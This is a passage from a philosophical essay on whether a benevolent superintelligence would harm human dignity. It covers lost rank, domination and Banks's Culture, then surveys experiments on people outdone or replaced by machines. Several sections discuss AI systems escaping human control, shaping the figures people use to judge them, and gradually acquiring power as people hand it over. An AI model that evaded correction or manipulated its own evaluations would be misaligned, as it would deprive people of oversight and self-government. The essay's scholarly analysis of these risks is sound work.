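But an AI system can run as many copies. The blogger madplay notes in *Dario Amodei’s 《Machines of Loving Grace》* that Amodei assumes millions of them. If 10 billion copies arrive and each counts as a mind, there are 18 billion minds in the ranking. Ana still outranks 4.8 billion of them, but she falls to about the 27th percentile. The best human falls to about the 44th and is below the median for the first time. In general, *n* billion superior copies multiply every human's percentile by 8/(8 + *n*).

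| Percentile among humans | With 1 superior mind | With 10 million copies | With 10 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human (about 100) | 100 | 99.9 | 44 |
| Ana (60) | 60 | 59.9 | 27 |
| A man near the bottom (10) | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Amodei's reply therefore still holds under his own assumption, since even 10 million copies would barely lower Ana's rank. It would take 1.6 billion to lower her to the middle. With many billions, though, it would be wrong to tell people that, because they had never been first, nothing had changed for them.

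Whether the copies should count separately is a simple version of Schwitzgebel's problem about beings that split and merge. If the copies are one mind running in many places, Ana is still at the 60th percentile. A chess player who loses to a program does not fall another ten thousand places because ten thousand other people have it on their phones. If the copies have different jobs and memories, it makes more sense to count each of them, but it is hard to believe that Ana's dignity depends on how we count them.

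The losses are also uneven. The best human falls by about 56 points, Ana by 33, and the man near the bottom by fewer than 6. This fits Turing's guess that intellectual people would mind most, but not a claim about human dignity, which is supposed to belong equally to everyone. If percentile mattered to dignity, a superintelligence would severely harm the dignity of Nobel laureates and barely affect that of people who had struggled at school.

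The clearest objection to the percentile version replaces the machines with people. Suppose better nutrition and schooling led to 10 billion more people, each cleverer than anyone alive today. Ana would fall to the 27th percentile just as before. But parents hope their children will surpass them, and few would say that these children had injured her dignity by being born.

The defender can answer that the brilliant children are human, so humanity would still be first. On this version of the argument, the rank belongs to the species and everyone shares in it. Doomen finds a similar idea in Kateb, who treats great achievements as evidence of the stature of the whole species, including people who could never have matched them. Ana may never have proved a theorem, but she can take pride in belonging to the same species as Isaac Newton. Amodei's reply does not address this kind of pride. A football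 supporter who has never scored a goal can still be heartbroken when her team drops out of the top division.

Her heartbreak is real, but the team that replaced hers did not wrong her. She keeps everything her team won, as Ana would keep Newton. A superintelligence would leave humans adding less to the record than they might have hoped, and people who care about human achievement would have good reason to regret that. Calling them vain would be unfair if they wanted people to go on discovering things. The charge would be fairer if they would rather leave a disease uncured than let a machine find the cure.

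### Evolution and caste

Some critics say that the wish to be first is a product of evolution rather than an insight into dignity. For most of human history, they argue, people with high status had better access to food, allies and mates. Those who hated to lose rank would have worked harder to keep it and left more descendants. People would therefore feel a fall in rank as an injury whether or not it was one.

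People usually raise this debunking argument as a suspicion, without working it out. *is superintelligence here already*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that members of that community give high status to their own intellectual abilities, and that the drive for status "will constantly play tricks on us". The author uses this to explain why they might find it hard to accept that machines had overtaken them. The same drive could equally explain why they would exaggerate the harm of being overtaken once they had accepted that it had happened.

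The argument may dismiss too much. Some tea stalls in India have kept separate cups for Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system. A Dalit man who feels humiliated when the owner reaches for the other cup presumably has the same evolved concern with status as everybody else. If a feeling's origin were enough to discredit it, his humiliation, like that of a man outdone by a machine, would be worthless as evidence, which nobody should accept.

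The debunker can avoid this problem by claiming only that, because of its origin, the feeling cannot establish the wrong by itself. The owner who keeps separate cups treats the man as unclean and as less than an equal, which would be wrong even if the man had grown up with the custom and felt nothing. His feeling is fitting because it matches an injury that others can identify without relying on the feeling. The owner of a superintelligence might also treat people as inferiors, but then the complaint would be about the owner's conduct.

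Caste also offers a closer comparison for the loss of rank. When Dalits win the right to drink from the same cups, a high-caste customer may feel degraded. He has lost a place above other people, and his distress may be as sincere as the Dalit man's. Yet nobody has denied his equal worth, and he has no complaint. A person who feels humiliated because humanity is no longer first resembles him in that she too has lost superiority. But the comparison is partly unfair to her, because his position required other people to be lower than they should have been, while humanity's position as the cleverest species did not depend on oppressing superintelligences.

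Debunking alone cannot defeat the rank argument. If someone had a sound independent reason to think that dignity rests on being the most capable mind, the evolutionary story would not refute it. But attempts to supply such a reason conflict with believers' acceptance of a greater mind, the equal worth of people with unequal abilities, and Kateb's own refusal to rank species by intelligence. Without such a reason, a defender can rely on little except the strength of people's feelings, which the debunker has given grounds to distrust.

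### Whether intelligence is the right ranking

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to an assumption both sides have shared so far, that a superintelligence would outrank humanity. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes a September 2023 exchange with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She asked him how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

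Vallor argues that "superhuman" means having human qualities to a greater degree. A cheetah runs faster than any person, but nobody calls it superhuman. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but more deeply. If beating people at a task were enough, she writes, superhumans would have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could. She thinks beating people at a "vast array" of tasks isn't enough either, unless a human being is just a versatile machine for completing tasks.

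The philosopher Sasha Mudd adds in *Prospect* that people value human intelligence partly for the effort of learning, which makes them more patient and more willing to question their prejudices. A student who works through a proof gains something she would not get by reading the answer, even if the answer came sooner and contained fewer mistakes. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026) questions the ranking on biological grounds. It argues that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth lack general intelligence, that mass extinctions do not spare clever species, and that intelligence creates threats to the species that has it, so its value is an open empirical question. This is a fair warning against assuming that the cleverest species is the most successful, but few people who speak of human dignity have meant that humans will outlast other species.

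Vallor's objection is strong against people who belittle themselves because a chatbot writes faster than they do. They have adopted the machine's standard, as Anders said T. had, and she reminds them that they have others. She adds that throughout the industrial age, people who profited from others' labour have encouraged workers to see themselves as slow, replaceable machines. On her account, the degradation comes from this way of talking about people, which they can resist, rather than from a machine's high score.

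The reach of Vallor's objection is less clear. She bases much of it on what AI systems lack, and says that today's tools are "dark inside". Mounk would object that how a system works does not determine what it can do. Shakespeare's neurons exchanged electrochemical signals, and nobody thinks less of the sonnets for that. A benevolent superintelligence might also turn out to be conscious, and wiser and kinder than any human. It would then be superhuman in Vallor's own sense, like Superman. If human dignity depended on having an inner life that machines lack, this discovery would threaten it, just as better machines threatened the air force cadets' dignity when it depended on being adaptable.

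Another of Vallor's remarks avoids this risk. She writes that someone who treats playing with their child as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. A father building a tower of blocks with his daughter is not trying to come first, so a machine that could build a taller tower or invent a funnier game would not have beaten him at anything, even if it were conscious. But if people should look to activities like this for what matters about being human, their dignity never rested on being the most capable kind of mind, and the first premise of the rank argument is false.

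## The argument from living permanently under a kindly superior

People who think humanity's rank has no bearing on dignity can still object to superintelligence. They say the injury lies in people's relation to a being that will look after them forever, however kindly. Similarly, a father may not mind that a machine can build a taller tower than his, but still object to it running his household. Even if it never raised its voice and was always right about bedtime, he would be living under it.

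### Yudkowsky on the Culture

Admirers of such a life often point to the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its thirty trillion people have no money or diseases and generally live about four hundred years. Benevolent AI systems called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, objects to this future, although he is enthusiastic about technology and wants people to outgrow their biological limits. He complains in part that the Culture demands so little of anyone. People play very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. When they want something, a Mind provides it instead of telling them to work out how to get it. They don't seem to grow cleverer with age, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they should grow into Minds themselves.

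Yudkowsky makes his main complaint through C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch. He points out that Aslan had mustered an army before the children arrived and defeats the Witch himself, and that the children are "just along for the ride". He thinks the Culture's humans are in the same position, because the Minds "usurp the role of main character". Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* supports this for at least one of the novels, *Excession*, whose protagonists are machines. She quotes another critic's remark that the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

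Yudkowsky expects readers to accuse him of having a soul too small to bear anyone better than himself. He answers that the universe is probably so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds far greater than his, and that "any shrivelable souls can already go ahead and shrivel". Those distant minds do not trouble him, but he objects to new ones "on your same playing field", at least if people could have had the same health, wealth and freedom without them. His claim is modest because it concerns what people would prefer if they gave up none of these benefits. He does not suggest that a dying woman should refuse a Mind's cure.

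He also does not want to ban greater minds forever. He would like existing people to become more intelligent at whatever pace is good for them, and then to decide what other minds to create. New people could be Minds from the start, or have emotions that don't make them feel overshadowed. Until then, he thinks any superintelligence should lack consciousness if possible. He promises not to create a conscious one on his own authority, because that would "amputate someone else's destiny".

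A reader replied that if people may grow into Minds, somebody will want to do it immediately and will then overshadow everyone else as much as a machine would. The reader called it "an odd moral stance" to hold that person back because the others were not ready for anyone so clever. Yudkowsky's plan therefore works only if everybody grows at a similar pace, which people are unlikely to choose without some pressure.

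### What defenders of the Culture answer

In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks insists that nobody in the Culture is exploited. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and human work is like a hobby. He also saw the difficulty that Yudkowsky raises, and writes that people "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless". His solution is to let people supervise as much as they want, and to have a Contact section that helps less fortunate civilisations so that the rest of the population can feel "vicariously useful".

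Yudkowsky objects that a Mind could do Contact's good works faster and better. He thinks the people who do them have been given "cute little roles" to give their lives meaning, as a parent lets a toddler help push the supermarket trolley. He adds that if life in the Culture is good, it needs no good works to justify it, and if it isn't, the Culture should change it. This second point is weaker, because a person can have an excellent life and still want to be of use to someone.

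One reader tried to show that Minds would need people after all, because economists have long argued that a country gains by trading even with a country that is worse at making everything. Another reader tested this with numbers. In the example, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a human can make one of either. To make a widget, the Mind gives up two gadgets, but the human gives up only one. If the human makes a widget and trades it to the Mind for one and a half gadgets, both gain.

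But this includes only the human's time, not the resources needed to keep her. If the same resources would support a second Mind, two Minds could together make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human could make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. A Mind that has already decided to keep the human can benefit from her work, but that benefit doesn't give it a reason to keep her.

The reader who appealed to trade also defended the Minds as protectors, since ambitious people have always tried to seize power and have wrecked many civilisations in the attempt. This defence is better because it gives people a strong reason to want the Minds, but it also makes the Minds their guardians.

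### Pets and wards

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers got control, they might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, has said that people would "want to be the family pet". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from Minsky's remark and argues that even the lucky outcome would be terrible.

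In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, BorisTheBrave (2025) sees the humans in Banks's novels as such pets. He thinks the Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, have either bred or persuaded the population into docility. He would expect thirty trillion people of several species to vary enormously, yet the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs a sociopath. Nobody raises an army of clones, although the technology would make it easy. He concludes that the Minds have "neutered" humans of any real influence.

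He deliberately reads against Banks's intention and refuses to explain anything by the needs of the story. The simplest explanation for the missing clones is that Banks did not want to write about them. A reader also reminded him that in *Look to Windward* two groups of citizens argue for centuries over a system of cable cars, which does not sound like how pets behave. But the essay does identify something disturbing about a pet's life. Breeders choose a spaniel's temperament to suit its owners, so its contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair to it.

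A well-kept spaniel probably has no complaint against its owner, because it has no plans for its life that he could override. People do have such plans. Someone who decided where a woman lived, whether she had children and when she died would wrong her by taking those decisions from her, even if he chose well. He would not wrong her merely by understanding her options better than she did.

Wardship is a closer comparison. A court may appoint a guardian for a man with severe dementia because he can no longer manage his money, not because the guardian is good with money. If the guardian's skill were reason enough, competent adults should also have guardians whenever someone else could manage their money better. A superintelligence could manage everyone's savings better than they do, but its arrival wouldn't make anyone less competent. Officials who put competent adults under its guardianship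 would be treating them as incapable.

People could become less competent relative to the world around them if machines made it too complicated. Suppose companies started using contracts that no human could follow. A woman who had always handled her own affairs would then need a guardian to rent a flat. She would have good reason to ask why anyone had allowed ordinary contracts to become unreadable.

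### The master who never interferes

Sparrow's main argument relies on the republican theory of freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. Republicans think freedom "requires more than going about life unimpeded", as *Digital Domination* (2025) puts it. This is a stricter standard than the more familiar view, on which people are free as long as nobody stops them doing what they want. Republicans consider a slave unfree even if his master never gives him an order.

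Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces whoever interferes to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A tax that citizens can challenge and repeal does not dominate them, even though it takes their money. Pettit compares the dominated person to a horse whose rider has let the reins go slack, so that it goes where it likes until he decides otherwise.

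Sparrow concludes that a friendly superintelligence would be a benevolent dictator, even if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their wishes. He thinks legitimate power has to be "hostage to reason", so that the public can stop rulers who fail to convince it, if necessary by overthrowing them. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any such attempt. He argues that even a system that would never want to harm people would have them at its mercy if it could harm them should it want to.

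This argument is about freedom, and it needs a further step to reach a conclusion about dignity. Sparrow supplies one by observing that people who depend on a powerful party learn to guess its wishes and avoid annoying it, as many employees and women know. He expects humanity to pander to a superintelligence as cats and dogs do to their owners. But people would have little reason to pander to a benevolent one, since flattery gains nothing from a ruler who is reliably kind to everyone. The remaining objection is that people would hold their freedom as a gift.

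Suppose a tenant has lived for thirty years in a flat whose owner is fond of her and would never turn her out. She has no lease. When she asks for one, he says, truthfully, that she doesn't need it. His refusal makes nothing in her daily life worse. But he could easily give her a right to stay and prefers her to depend on his good nature, so she could reasonably feel that he does not regard her as an equal. This seems to be the best argument connecting domination to dignity. It applies most clearly where the powerful party could give people protection and withholds it.

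The theory may also set too strict a standard for freedom. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) observes that the tallest ninety per cent of the population could, in principle, kill or enslave the shortest tenth. If the bare possibility were enough for domination, short people would be unfree today. A republican can answer that tall people have no leader and no wish to combine, and that police and courts would oppose them if they tried. A superintelligence could act as a single agent, and no court could enforce a judgment against it. This difference is large but still one of degree, and Pettit himself allows that domination can be more or less intense.

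### Looking a superior in the eye

Another version of the complaint is about recognition. People learn that they count as equals partly from how others treat them, and a vastly superior mind may be unable to sincerely treat them as equals. Pettit's "eyeball test" for a free society is whether citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow says humans would fail this test when facing a superintelligence because "we will not be its equals".

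That phrase conflates equality of ability with equality of power. A shop assistant can look a Nobel laureate in the eye while selling him a newspaper, though he knows far more than she does. She would find it harder if he owned her flat and could evict her on a whim. The test detects differences in power, even when the landlord is less able than his tenant.

Respect for a person does not require an equal mind either. A superintelligence could keep its promises to someone, listen to her, and take no for an answer. It could also praise her work, and praise from a better judge is often worth more, as when a music teacher praises a student. If she suspected that it was only being kind, she could ask, because the benevolent superintelligence tells the truth, though the answer might hurt her self-esteem. Her friends and colleagues would still recognise her as one of themselves. In G. W. F. Hegel's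 story of a master and his slave, the master is the one who lacks recognition, because recognition from a person he looks down on is worth little to him. By that reasoning, a superintelligence might suffer from having no equals, but humans would not, since they would still have billions of other humans as equals.

A harder problem is knowing whether one is being treated as an equal. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, borrows the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Suppose a superintelligence gives one town a hospital and another a railway. It may have weighed both towns' interests equally, but by reasoning no human could follow. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which a diligent reader could eventually work through. The towns could still compare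 how long their residents lived, but Rost warns that a system so good at prediction could also shape the figures people used to judge it. People would then have to take its word that it was treating them fairly.

This is a real loss, and human company does not make up for it. It arises because the machine allocates the hospital. If the towns only asked for its advice and made the decision themselves, they could argue with each other about fairness in the usual way.

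### Ability with and without power

All these arguments assume that the superior mind is both cleverer than people and powerful over them. It helps to separate the two.

| | No power over people | Power over people |
|---|---|---|
| Far greater ability | A superintelligence that gives advice, which people can ignore or switch off | A superintelligence that governs kindly and that nobody can remove |
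| Ordinary human ability | A neighbour | A kind husband in a country where a wife needs his permission to take a job |

A wife whose working life legally depends on her husband's consent has a complaint even if he has never refused her anything and she is much cleverer than he is. The law denies that she is his equal. People governed by a superintelligence they cannot remove could make the same complaint. People who consult one they can remove could not, although it surpasses them in ability by just as much. The complaint therefore does not depend on who is more able, so lost status does not explain it.

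Greater ability does make domination harder to end. The wife can campaign to change the law, and countries have repealed such laws. Rost notes that republicans usually recommend remedies of this kind, such as restricting an institution's mandate, strengthening oversight or replacing officials. He thinks none of these would work where the power comes from the gap in ability itself. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate because they understand enough about what it does, but they would not understand a superintelligence that well.

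If he is right, the top left of the table may be impossible to build. Any superintelligence could escape people's control, so it would have power over them even if it never used that power. People who object to domination would then have a reason to object to every superintelligence, but they would still be objecting to its power rather than its ability. Similarly, villagers have good reason to oppose a dye that a factory can't make without poisoning their river, even if they have nothing against its colour. Yudkowsky's distant minds also show that a mind can have great ability without having power over us, provided it is far enough away.

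His complaint about main characters fits the table less neatly. An adviser that people could switch off might still be right so often that nobody asked anyone else. People would then lose the sense of being needed, as the mathematician did when her colleagues stopped consulting her, even though no one had dominated them. A distant superior that outranked them by as much would take nothing from them, so rank does not explain the loss here either. They would miss having a part to play, which supports the welfare claim better than the dignity claim.

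### From space or from a laboratory

Suppose instead that the superior minds are visitors from another star who govern Earth wisely for ten years, without asking anyone's permission, and then leave. People would regain their freedom but not first place, because they would now know that greater minds existed. Someone who felt that her dignity had returned when the visitors left could not have been worried about rank.

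If the visitors decide when the ten years are over, their departure is one more favour. But if people can make them leave, the visitors' power was limited all along, and people were less dominated even in the first year.

Living under a superior permanently is worse than doing so for a time. Nobody can look forward to its end, children grow up without ever having known a government that people could remove, and no later generation can correct the arrangement if it turns out to be a mistake. Fuller, in *how to keep our dignity while ceding human preeminence*, gives a mundane reason why the gap in ability might last, which is that a human brain, unlike a computer, has to fit through a mother's pelvis. But permanence seems to aggravate domination rather than to be a separate injury, since having a brilliant adviser forever is no more degrading than having one for ten years.

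The experience of living under the mind would be the same whether it came from space or from a laboratory, but its origin affects who is responsible. The visitors in the example would be responsible for choosing to rule, though no one would be responsible for the evolution that produced them. If the superior were a machine, people would have set it up themselves, and its builders could be held responsible for what they did.

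Al-Rodhan attaches great importance to this. He warns about the end of human primacy and suggests that humans may be the first civilisational species to bring it on themselves and the last with the opportunity to choose a different path, which would make the loss permanent.

A loss of position is not obviously worse for being self-inflicted. A king who abdicates gives up a high position but wrongs nobody by doing so. Humanity's case is different because a few companies would abdicate on behalf of everyone else and everyone born later. But this is the objection about consent again, and it would apply to anything the companies imposed on people permanently.

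Al-Rodhan seems to use "primacy" to mean both being the cleverest species and being in charge of human affairs. In the first sense, his warning repeats the argument from lost rank. In the second, it is about power, and the second half of the warning becomes serious, because people who are no longer in charge cannot choose a different path. He also proposes to link dignity to intelligence and agency, and not to biology alone. This would be fairer to conscious machines, but it is risky for someone worried about human dignity, because a superintelligence might have more intelligence and agency than humans do.

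### Parents and God

If living under a superior were always degrading, it should be degrading even in cases that most people accept. Luck (2024) considers several such cases in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow. God, if he exists, can interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody can overthrow him. He fails the eyeball test more badly than any machine. Luck finds that each of Sparrow's reasons for saying that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people also applies to God. Anyone who accepts those reasons, including believers, should therefore hope that God does not exist.

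Some republicans might accept this conclusion. Most believers would say that being in God's power does not degrade them. They could point out that a perfectly good being cannot want to do wrong, whereas Sparrow's machine merely happens not to. Sparrow doubts that a mind with such fixed limits would count as an agent at all. Luck answers that most people could not bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. If Luck is right, a machine with equally firm limits might be an agent too. The remaining difference is that people cannot be as sure of the machine as believers are of God.

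Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy. But children need care that adults do not, and Luck does not claim otherwise. Childhood also ends, and wise parents work to make themselves unnecessary. By the time their daughter is twenty, she can ignore their advice. A mother who still ran her forty-year-old son's life would be degrading him even if she ran it well. A permanent superior is more like this mother than like a toddler's parent, unless it helps people grow up in the way Yudkowsky hopes.

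Luck's own defence of a friendly superintelligence rests on two imagined futures. In both, humanity grows decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. In one future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other life. In the other, the superintelligence prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although people in it are dominated. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while somebody can still stop them when that is right.

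The example shows that uncontrolled power can do enough good to be worth having, but not that people lose nothing under it. Luck agrees that they would be less free. The example also justifies less power than a ruler would have. A machine that could only block an interstellar massacre would leave people in charge of their schools, taxes and daily routines.

Luck then imagines a benevolent alien civilisation that could interfere on Earth but would do so only when it was right. He finds the wish that no such civilisation existed suspect and self-centred, and he is right, since the aliens presumably enjoy their lives. The same objection does not apply to declining to build a ruler, because a machine that nobody builds has no life to lose. Luck himself is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

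### A superintelligence that holds back

Designers could try to give people the benefits of a superior mind without the domination, perhaps with a system that answers questions, cures diseases and otherwise leaves people alone. According to Rost, this is hard because a superintelligence that submits to human correction accepts limits it could overcome. If it sincerely wants to accept them, its builders have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Otherwise, they have found barriers that no intelligence can get round, which nobody has yet demonstrated, or the system is less capable than everyone supposed. Rost leaves open that a system might decide to accept correction because people's trust made it more effective.

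People could also undo the limits themselves. A town council might let the system plan the bus routes and be so pleased with the results that it hands over the budget and, later, the schools. Each vote would be fair, and the system need not have requested any of these powers. Rost expects crises to have the same effect, since it is hard to tell the most capable party to stay out of an emergency. After thirty years, the council might still have the right to take back the schools but no longer employ anyone who knew how to run one.

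He thinks that having several systems check one another, and strict legal limits on what each may do, might prevent some of this but would not solve the problem of domination, for which he says political philosophers need a new theory. On Pettit's strict definition he is right, because a machine that chooses not to interfere still has the power to do so.

The strict definition seems less compelling here, though. The landlord in the earlier example wronged his tenant by refusing her a lease he could have given. If he gave her the lease and put the flat in the hands of independent trustees, he might still be cunning enough to find a way to evict her, but she could hardly say that this meant he looked down on her. Similarly, a superintelligence that had given people every form of control it could would still be dangerous in principle, but it would be difficult to say that it or its builders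 denied anyone's equal worth.

### Bostrom on human and posthuman dignity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more optimistic about people living beside their superiors. His paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* is mainly about humans who use technology to become healthier and much more intelligent, but its argument bears on machines too. Bostrom thinks posthumans could have dignity in two senses, as moral status and as excellence, and he calls human and posthuman dignity "compatible and complementary".

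Bostrom is answering Francis Fukuyama, who fears that enhanced people would cause others to lose some of their moral status. Bostrom replies that there is no fixed amount of moral status to share. Western societies extended it to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, and those who already had it kept theirs. He sees no reason why including posthumans should be different. His reply also helps answer another of Al-Rodhan's worries, that giving full moral status to machines without human vulnerability could undermine human dignity, because a patient is still entitled to the same respect after a machine acquires rights.

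First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"* reads Bostrom as saying that there is nothing to fear if everyone agrees that all kinds of posthuman have equal dignity. People have equal worth even when others deny it, but agreement affects how they are treated, and the posthumans would have to agree too. The groups in Bostrom's examples won recognition from people no more capable than they were, whereas ordinary humans would depend on the restraint of far more capable beings.

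Bostrom answers that the laws of modern societies already stop citizens from enslaving one another, even though people's abilities differ greatly. This is persuasive for moderate enhancement. A physicist's great ability gives her no power over her neighbours, because the police could still arrest her if she tried to enslave them.

Bostrom acknowledges that this protection might fail against a being, possibly a superintelligent machine, that could take over the planet alone or in a small group. He says the creator of such a being would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations, and should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not doing so. These requirements address danger and would satisfy someone who wanted a kind master, but they do not give people any control over it, which is what Sparrow was asking for. It is easiest to believe that human and posthuman dignity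 are compatible where laws bind both sides, and Bostrom says little about how they could coexist where laws cannot do this.

Bostrom's other sense of dignity, discussed in *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), is a kind of excellence that comes in degrees and that beings other than humans can have. A superintelligence might have more of it than any person without reducing what a person has. But people could lose some of their own dignity by relying on the machine. In the earlier essay, Bostrom says the inhabitants of Huxley's *Brave New World* lack dignity partly because their rulers discourage them from thinking independently or taking the initiative. People who asked a kind machine about everything could stop doing both without being discouraged. The danger would be greatest for those who grew up with such a machine, and a superintelligence that cared about them would sometimes have to refuse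 to answer.

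## Experiments on people outdone or replaced by machines

Ana, the mathematician and the tenant without a lease are invented, so a writer can give them whatever feelings suit the argument. Psychologists and economists have put real people in comparable positions. They have no superintelligence to test people against, so they have used photographs of robots, imagined job losses, a poker tournament and a market in home-made computer games.

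Someone who dislikes being outdone by a machine may be ashamed. She may instead think that somebody has humiliated her, worry that humans are losing what sets them apart, or fear for her wages. Experimenters have tested the worry about human distinctiveness and the fear for wages fairly directly. They have mostly measured things related to shame, such as confidence, pride and threats to self-worth, rather than shame itself. They have barely studied humiliation, since nobody in these experiments mocks the loser or takes away her say in decisions.

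### Losing a job to a robot

If people feel ashamed before machines because machines are better, losing a job to one should hurt badly. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni tested something close to this in 11 scenario studies and surveys. Over 2,000 people from Europe and North America took part, according to *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), an announcement from TUM, the university where two of the researchers worked.

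Participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its staff with new employees or with robots. The researchers randomly assigned them to judge the choice either as outsiders or as one of the employees losing their jobs (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019). Among outsiders, 67% preferred that other humans get the jobs, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own (Reynolds, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 2019). The researchers found the same reversal when they asked how sad, angry or frustrated people felt.

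Participants also said that being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less than being replaced by another person. The researchers attribute this to people comparing themselves less with machines than with each other. People who had recently become unemployed showed the same pattern, so it does not depend entirely on imagining the loss of a job.

This counts against a simple theory of Promethean shame. On that theory, a worker who had adopted the machine's standard, as Anders thought T. had, should take being replaced by a robot as a judgment on himself. Most people took it less personally than being replaced by a colleague. But the researchers only compared reactions to the two rivals, so people may still have felt some shame at losing to a robot. A cashier, for example, might be slightly ashamed beside a self-checkout till and very ashamed beside a quicker cashier.

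They also found that self-worth suffered less when the replacement was a human who relied on technology such as AI. The rival being human therefore cannot fully explain the loss of self-worth. People may mind a defeat less when they can attribute it to equipment, as a runner minds being overtaken by a cyclist less than by another runner.

The outsiders objected to robots on behalf of workers who tended to take the opposite view when asked about themselves. This matters for the dignity claim too, because someone who writes that machines will degrade ordinary people may be describing how those people's situation looks from outside.

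The people who found a robot less threatening to their self-worth than a new colleague found it more threatening to their economic future, because a robot can make a skill worthless everywhere, while a colleague takes only one post. Carrier Management (2022) describes a study of 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer, in which those who worked with industrial robots reported more burnout and rudeness at work. The same researchers asked 400 people online to write about things they valued in themselves or their lives, such as friends, athletics or a sense of humour, and found that this may reduce fears of workplace robots.

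That result fits poorly with the advice Fuchs drew from the earlier studies, that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than a boost to their self-esteem. If the fear were purely about wages, thinking about one's sense of humour should not help, since it does not replace lost income. Worries about pay and about worth may be mixed together. Alternatively, a pleasant exercise may calm people about nearly everything, including money.

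### Losing to a machine at one's own work

The job studies date from before chatbots, when most people met robots in factories or films. Even then, people in a Cornell experiment lost confidence when they did worse than a robot they were competing against, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *When It's Humans Versus Robots, People Don't Like to Lose* (2019). But when psychologists led participants to believe that an artificial agent had outscored them on an intelligence task, the participants went on to do better, as long as they did not feel threatened or uncomfortable.

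*Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports a larger experiment. Its 797 participants imagined they had just finished a poker tournament and had either tied with or lost to a human or AI opponent. They then said how willing they would be to work with that opponent on something unrelated. They were generally more willing to work with the AI than with the human. However, participants who lost to the AI trusted it much less than those who tied with it. They doubted its goodwill and integrity, and even rated it less competent, although it had won.

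HIIG attributes this to envy, self-doubt and threatened self-esteem, and suggests that people withdraw from a superior rival to protect themselves. A defender of Anders would also predict withdrawal, since ashamed people hide. But the experiment measured trust and willingness to collaborate, and HIIG's explanation comes from older research on how people react to each other. Some of the distrust may be sensible, because poker rewards bluffing and a machine that wins at it has shown that it can deceive. This would not explain why participants thought less of the machine's competence, which looks more like self-protection.

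For creative work, the best evidence points the other way. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) report seven main experiments and four supplementary ones, with 6,801 participants in all. They showed everyone the same jokes, stories, poems or pictures, but told some people that an AI system had made them and others that a human peer had. Those who believed the work came from an AI system were more confident that they could make such work themselves. In one experiment, which Waikar describes in *Knock, Knock. Who's There?*, they were also more likely to think their own cartoon captions were funny, though independent raters found the two groups' captions equally funny.

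Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison, in which people judge their own ability against someone else's. People assume that AI is poor at creative work, so they feel talented beside it. The quality of the joke or picture made no difference, because people relied on what they already believed about AI in general. The effect was weaker in factual subjects, where people expect AI to match or outdo them.

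These experiments test self-esteem and seem to support the job studies, since in both a human rival does more harm than a machine. Granulo and his colleagues thought this was because people hardly compare themselves with machines, whereas Reich and Teeny think people do make the comparison and judge themselves better. If Granulo and his colleagues are right, machines could go on improving without hurting anyone's self-esteem much. But if Reich and Teeny are right, the protection should weaken as people learn how good machines have become, and the smaller effect in factual subjects is a sign of this.

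In the first study in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 296 Americans each designed three small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, then bought one another's games with real money. Two-thirds of them, chosen at random, also watched an AI system redesign a game with no human help. The AI had one attempt and could not test the result, while the participants had three rounds of changes and could play their game in between. In a second study, 180 professionals from creative industries designed games for other people to buy.

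Amateur designers predicted that buyers would offer about 9 cents less for the AI's game than for their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. But buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the participants'. The professionals did better than the amateurs but still lost to the AI. Designers changed their predictions as soon as they had read the AI's one-paragraph description of its idea, before they had seen the game. Reading it was enough to make them give up the belief that, in Reich and Teeny's experiments, had protected people's confidence.

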